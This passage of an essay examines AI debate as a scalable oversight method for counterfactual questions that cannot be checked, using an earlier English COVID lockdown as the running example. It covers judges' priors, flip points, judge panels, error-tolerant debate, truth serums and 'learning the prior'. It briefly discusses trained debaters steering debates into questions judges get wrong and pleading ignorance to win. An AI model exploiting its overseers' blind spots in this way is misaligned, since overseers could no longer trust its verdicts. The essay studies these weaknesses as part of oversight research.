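If the debates leave the judge at 70%, the score doesn't change. If they raise the judge to 85%, the score worsens to about 0.37. If they persuade the judge that the record can't settle the question, the judge moves to 50% and the score improves to 0.25. Debate could then be useful by showing judges how little they know, even if it didn't make anyone's verdict more reliable.

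The experimenters could also let the debaters read the simulation's code, so that both know the true answer but neither can prove it. This would test the original hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, in a setting where the judge can't check the last claim. If judges did better than chance, the reason would have to be something other than evidence, possibly that AI models tend to argue more persuasively for what they believe, as they did in the earlier debates about moral dilemmas.

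If the second run draws new random numbers after 15 March, it shows what might happen in a country like this one, which puts it at Pearl's level of intervention. To find out what would have happened in this particular spring, the experimenters have to keep everybody's luck the same. Restarting the sequence of random numbers from the same point isn't enough, because as soon as one infection fails to happen, each later number applies to a different event. The program would have to attach every random number to a particular person and day, including for meetings that never took place in the first run. The programmer decides what "the same luck" means for those meetings, so the simulated version of Stalnaker's untossed coin has a definite answer only because somebody wrote one into the program.

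IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme that used simulations to score what it called counterfactual forecasts. According to its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, intelligence analysts make such claims when they review a failure and conclude that a better method would have prevented it, and those conclusions often become lessons for the future. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* states that nobody had systematically studied how to improve such reasoning. Because "we can't re-run history in the real world", the programme tested its methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

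The closest recent work with AI is *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecasting benchmark built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop rival civilisations. A forecaster receives a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future, and the benchmark then continues the game and scores the answers. Lee and colleagues say they used a simulated world partly because counterfactual questions are hard to score in the real one. A setup like this would provide most of the missing experiment if it also had two debaters, a judge whose beliefs the experimenters had recorded, and a second run from a saved game.

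The simulation might still not resemble a real country closely enough. Simulated residents follow rules that somebody wrote, and the experimenters know how often each set of rules occurs, so they can tell when a judge's 70% is too high, which nobody can do for a judge's 70% about England. A failure in the simulation would therefore be more informative than a success. If debates made judges more confident but no more accurate when residents could follow only two sets of rules, it would be hard to trust debates about a real country. If debates worked well in the simulation, judges might still do worse with real people, whose behaviour may not follow either set.

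## Verdicts that show how far they depend on the judge

Instead of naming Alice or Bob as the winner, the judge could report that nobody can answer the question from the available evidence, or say how the answer changes with the prior. Either would be more informative than a bare "yes" from a judge whose prior the reader doesn't know.

### Rewarding debaters who admit ignorance

The original debate proposal already allows for a third answer, because Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it. Without the need to justify it, debaters could win every time by saying that nobody knows. In the vacation example, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Bob can defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

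Their more exact example is a debate about a board game, limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to settle who wins. They then play, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves. If she survives that long, she has shown that the debate is too short to settle the question.

In the lockdown debate, Alice could claim that England's daily counts leave the question open, and present both the order model and the visible-deaths model as proof. The judge can check that both models fit the counts and that they imply cuts of 50% and 10%. Bob can answer with a case that one of the models predicts wrongly, such as New Zealand's early lockdown. So even though nobody can check the counterfactual, the judge can check much of the argument that the record doesn't settle it.

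Rival models are too easy to construct. A model in which the English obey only orders issued after the spring equinox, which fell on 20 March in 2020, fits the daily counts perfectly and implies that people would have ignored an order on 16 March. Any sensible judge would reject this model, but no daily count contradicts it, so the judge has to use a prior to reject it. Unless judges require rival models to be plausible, debaters can plead ignorance about everything, but with that requirement the judges' priors determine which pleas succeed.

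Irving and colleagues call this a balance issue, since debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They add that developers would notice if debaters kept pleading ignorance, but might not notice if Alice gave a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out. The second failure seems more worrying for unresolvable counterfactuals, because a judge who is already 90% sure of the order model may give Bob's objection little weight.

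Some newer protocols can withhold an answer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. According to UK AISI, the protocol returns no answer when small changes in those probabilities would change the result. That would presumably block a verdict that rested on a probability of 0.51. It wouldn't help when one judge assigns 0.7 and another 0.3, because both are well away from the threshold.

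*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. It also proves that the protocol is "instance optimal", which roughly means that no other rules for the debaters can do better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of the human judgments.

### The prior at which the verdict flips

A judge could also report a range and a flip point, which is the prior at which the verdict changes. For the simplified England, the cut in deaths ranges from 10% to 50%. If the judge picks the likelier side, the verdict on "at least 30%" changes from "no" to "yes" when the probability of the order model passes 0.5. Readers can then work out the verdict from their own prior.

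Some questions have no flip point, so a debate's verdict on them doesn't depend on how the judge weighs the two models. If the question is whether deaths would have fallen by at least 5%, the answer is "yes" for any judge who considers only these models, because both imply it. The answer is "no" at every prior if the threshold is raised to 60%.

The flip point also depends on the decision rule. A judge who thinks that wrongly saying "no" is three times as bad as wrongly saying "yes" should say "yes" whenever the order model is more than 25% likely. The judge with a prior of 0.3 would then switch to "yes" without changing any belief about England. A published verdict should therefore state the rule as well as the prior.

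Evidence moves the flip point. If the debaters produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of L in favour of the order model, the judge should say "yes" when the prior odds times L exceed 1, so the verdict flips at a prior of

1 / (1 + L).

Applied to the evidence from places where orders came before visible deaths, this gives:

| Evidence the judge accepts | Likelihood ratio | Prior at which the verdict flips |
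|---|---|---|
| England's daily counts only | 1 | 0.50 |
| People elsewhere obeyed early, with even odds that those places resemble England | 1.86 | 0.35 |
| People elsewhere obeyed early, in places that certainly resemble England | 4 | 0.20 |

Stating the prior above which the verdict is yes separates the debate's contribution from the judge's prior. The judges who started at 0.7 and 0.3 give opposite verdicts, but both could accept "Yes, for anyone who started above 0.35" as a description of the evidence.

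Developers could ask judges for a probability before and after the debate and calculate the likelihood ratio from the two. A judge who moves from 0.30 to 0.44 has gone from odds of 0.43 to 0.79, so the debate multiplied the odds by about 1.83. A judge who moves from 0.70 to 0.81 has multiplied them by about the same amount. If two judges' ratios are very different, they disagree about what the evidence means as well as about the starting probability. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes something similar for feedback in general: modeling what evaluators believe and interpreting their feedback in that light. It also works out the conditions under which ambiguity remains.

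The quality of a range depends on which models are on the list. If Bob adds a model in which people tire of an early lockdown and deaths rise by 5%, the range widens to between a 5% rise and a 50% fall. One debater could propose a range, and the other could win by finding a model that fits the record but gives a result outside that range. But the equinox model shows why the judge would still have to decide which models belong on the list, and the list would still leave out any model that nobody has thought of.

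### Panels of judges

Developers could recruit judges who hold different priors instead of asking one judge to imagine them. For example, five judges might give the order model probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. On England's counts alone, they vote three to two for "yes". If the debaters then show that people obeyed early in places that certainly resemble England, the flip point drops to 0.2 and the vote becomes four to one. If developers publish the split, readers can see that the answer depends on the judge, which they couldn't learn from the majority verdict alone.

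Unanimity is harder to interpret. If all five judges grew up in places where people do as the government says, they might all start above 0.6 and all say "yes". Their agreement would look like strong evidence but come from one shared assumption. Voting cancels errors only when judges make different ones. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time if they err independently, but only 70% of the time if they always err together.

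Juries in Carro and colleagues' experiment had this weakness. When most of a jury's members started with the wrong general belief, the jury usually voted for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges, whom developers might identify by how well they agree with the majority or by separate tests of reasoning. Using agreement with the majority would make a shared error worse, because it would give more weight to the judges who share it.

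Judges can also pick up the same error while investigating. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalyses earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to help, and suggests that people had probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. No panel member knows the answer to an unresolvable counterfactual, so a panel following this strategy would agree with the AI unanimously.

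### Arguments that survive some wrong judgments

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way to make debate tolerate judges' errors without knowing where they are. The proposal assumes that judges answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may choose up to a share ε of the questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds under every such change.

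For example, if there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers. Alice loses if her whole case rests on one of them. But if she has 11 arguments, each sufficient by itself and resting on a different answer, Bob can't remove them all.

Alice's case about England rests on the answer to whether people would have obeyed an order on 16 March, and Bob can win by rewriting that answer. His win would show only that her claim didn't survive, not that an early order would have failed. If the two swap roles and Bob tries to establish that deaths would have fallen by less than 30%, Alice can defeat him by rewriting the same answer. Running the debate both ways would therefore show that both cases depend on the judge's view of obedience.

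Bob needs a rule for choosing which answers to rewrite, but a list covering every possible question would be far too long. In Irving's solution, which borrows from cross-examination, the developers freeze a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. They ask Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time, and test him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject more than his allowance. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

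A more basic difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask them, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that judges answer most of them correctly. A mistaken causal model is an especially serious problem because it can cause many related errors. If 200 of the 1,000 questions depend on how readily people obey, a judge who is wrong about obedience could get all 200 wrong, far more than an allowance of ten.

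Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that no experiment can verify ε, because many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get more accurate answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

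The first reply works for questions that people answer badly because they are rushed or untrained. But a larger team can't observe what the English would have done on 16 March either, and its members may share the original judge's prior. The second reply sets ε to a convenient value, which is no evidence that judges meet the limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly leaves its users to supply, for each application, two rates that its guarantees depend on: how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

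### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Economists and psychologists have tried to reward careful answers to unresolvable questions by scoring people against each other. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted),

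where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

If 40% of respondents say "yes", an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths by at least 30%, and 60% say "no", while the average predictions were 25% and 75%, then "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "no" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people expected. The scoring encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who favours "yes" should expect it to be more common than the average person predicts.

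MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page describes projects applying the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest "yes" about the lockdown may still be wrong. The method's guarantee also assumes that people start with the same prior about how opinions are distributed and differ only because they have since received different information.

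Prelec and two colleagues later looked for the truth in surprisingly common answers, meaning those that more people give than the group predicts. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so the correct answer is more common than people predict. This works because an informed minority exists. Nobody has observed what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March, so a surprisingly common answer about it needn't come from people who know more.

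Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method, reciprocal scoring. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate teams and pay each one for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues first tested this on ten questions with known outcomes, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates,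 the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

They then tried questions that nobody could resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved correlated at 0.83. The teams expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy.

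One of their forecasts did resolve. The pooled median for American deaths in 2020 without any sudden change of policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so it wasn't an extreme outcome by their own estimates, but the median was still far too low. Later studies supported the low rankings they gave to contact tracing and to a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many real American ones, which may explain part of the difference.

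### Agreement and common priors

The forecasters may have agreed because they all understood epidemics well. They may also have read the same models and news stories and started with similar assumptions. Reciprocal scoring rewards both kinds of agreement equally. If both teams give the order model a probability of 0.7, they both forecast a 38% cut in English deaths and earn perfect scores. They would also earn perfect scores if they both gave it 0.3 and forecast a 22% cut.

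Karger and colleagues' own theory depends on this. To rule out lazy agreement, such as everybody answering zero, they assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that all of them expect serious research to lead to the same answer. They call this last assumption a common prior. In their more formal model, each forecaster receives an estimate centred on the truth, with a random error that shrinks as the forecaster works harder, so the average of many estimates is close to the truth.

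That conclusion fails if everyone's estimate is off in the same direction. If the true cut was 10% and everyone's information is centred on 38%, more work brings the forecasts closer together around 38%, which is still 28 percentage points too high.

The incentive can also suppress honest disagreement. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic about lockdowns earns more by predicting that optimism than by correcting it. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but put the average difference at only 15%.

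Karger and colleagues mention a variant that fits the lockdown question better. Its inventors identified four schools of thought about China and asked forecasters to predict what each would say. For the lockdown question, forecasters would predict the estimates of people who think the public follows orders and of people who think it responds to visible danger. A good forecaster would predict close to 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, so the result would still show the disagreement.

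### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed writing down a prior and testing it against data. He was concerned that a neural network trained on past questions applies its own implicit prior to new ones, and that this prior may be nothing like a thoughtful person's. He wanted the assumptions that carry over from old questions to new ones to be human.

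In the simplest version, an AI searches for a few pages of background material, called Z. These might contain forecasting rules, assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is, and they predict individual outcomes on the supposition that it is true. The AI looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + sum over past cases of log P(outcome | case, Z).

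People then use the winning Z to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. No one has to read all the past cases, because each prediction concerns only one case.

The following invented example compares two candidate texts on ten past emergencies.

| | "People follow orders" | "People respond to visible danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior plausibility | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability given to each actual outcome | 0.8 | 0.6 |
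| Total score | −3.4 | −5.5 |

The first text wins despite its lower prior, because it predicted the past cases better. This would improve on asking a judge for a hunch, because the assumptions would be written down and the AI could test them against far more history than any judge could read.

But if both texts give every past outcome the same probability, their scores differ only in the first term, and the second text wins because people found it more plausible at the start. Despite its name, the method takes a human prior as an input. Past cases can correct that prior only where the competing models assign them different probabilities.

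It might even hide the uncertainty. Christiano intended Z to describe a spread of possibilities, so it could include a 70% probability for the order model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that the procedure as he described it seems to select only the most probable set of assumptions. A judge who thinks the order model is 70% likely would then use that model alone and expect deaths to fall by 50% instead of 38%.

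A few pages probably can't hold everything a powerful AI has learned, so Christiano also considered a Z as large as a library. Two AIs would debate how plausible this Z is and what it implies, citing short passages to a human judge. He acknowledges that debate would then have to implement the "right" prior, which he calls a particularly challenging case. In the England example, that would mean using one debate to supply the prior for another.

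Nobody has made the full scheme work. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes said she knew of no version that seemed likely to work. Christiano later came to think Z would have to resemble the internal structure of a neural network, which would be much harder to read than a library.

### The case for relying on a judge's prior

None of these methods removes the prior, but neither does any alternative to debate. A historian, an epidemiologist or a minister who says what an earlier lockdown would have done also needs a causal model, because the record contains only one lockdown date. Without a debate, that person still relies on the model's assumptions but has no opponent who might question them.

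Debate can at least make the assumptions visible. Readers of the Covid-19 Inquiry's summary couldn't tell that the simulation had also moved the voluntary measures until the statistics regulator pointed it out. An opponent in a debate would have had a strong incentive to point it out immediately. When Alice and Bob have narrowed their dispute to whether people would have obeyed on 16 March, everyone can see which belief determines the verdict. But this helps a reader only if the judge reports that belief along with the winner.

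Once developers have found the belief, they can test it on similar questions that do resolve. They might give the judge 100 emergencies from other places and ask how likely it is that people obeyed before they could see the danger. If the judge answers "70%" each time and people obeyed in only 40 cases, its 70% for England looks too high. Lowering it to 40% would take it below the flip point and change the verdict to "no". If people obeyed in 71 cases, developers have some reason to trust the judge's prior, and a prior with a good track record is a reasonable basis for a verdict that nobody can check.

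UK AISI includes tests of this kind in its safety case sketch, but warns that good judgement on questions with known answers may not carry over to the rest. There is a specific reason to worry about this with counterfactuals, because two judges could give identical answers about all 100 emergencies and still disagree about England. One gives 70% because the English seem like everyone else, and the other gives 30% because they seem unusually stubborn. Their identical track records provide no reason to prefer either judge.

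Developers can test how well such records usually carry over to other settings. They could adjust a judge's probabilities using hurricane cases and test the adjustments on epidemics, or use epidemics in Asia and test on epidemics in Europe. Applying the adjustments to England becomes more reasonable if they keep helping in places and situations unlike the ones they came from. Otherwise, the judge's record abroad is weak evidence about its reliability on 16 March. Even a long run of successes would come only from cases that somebody could score.
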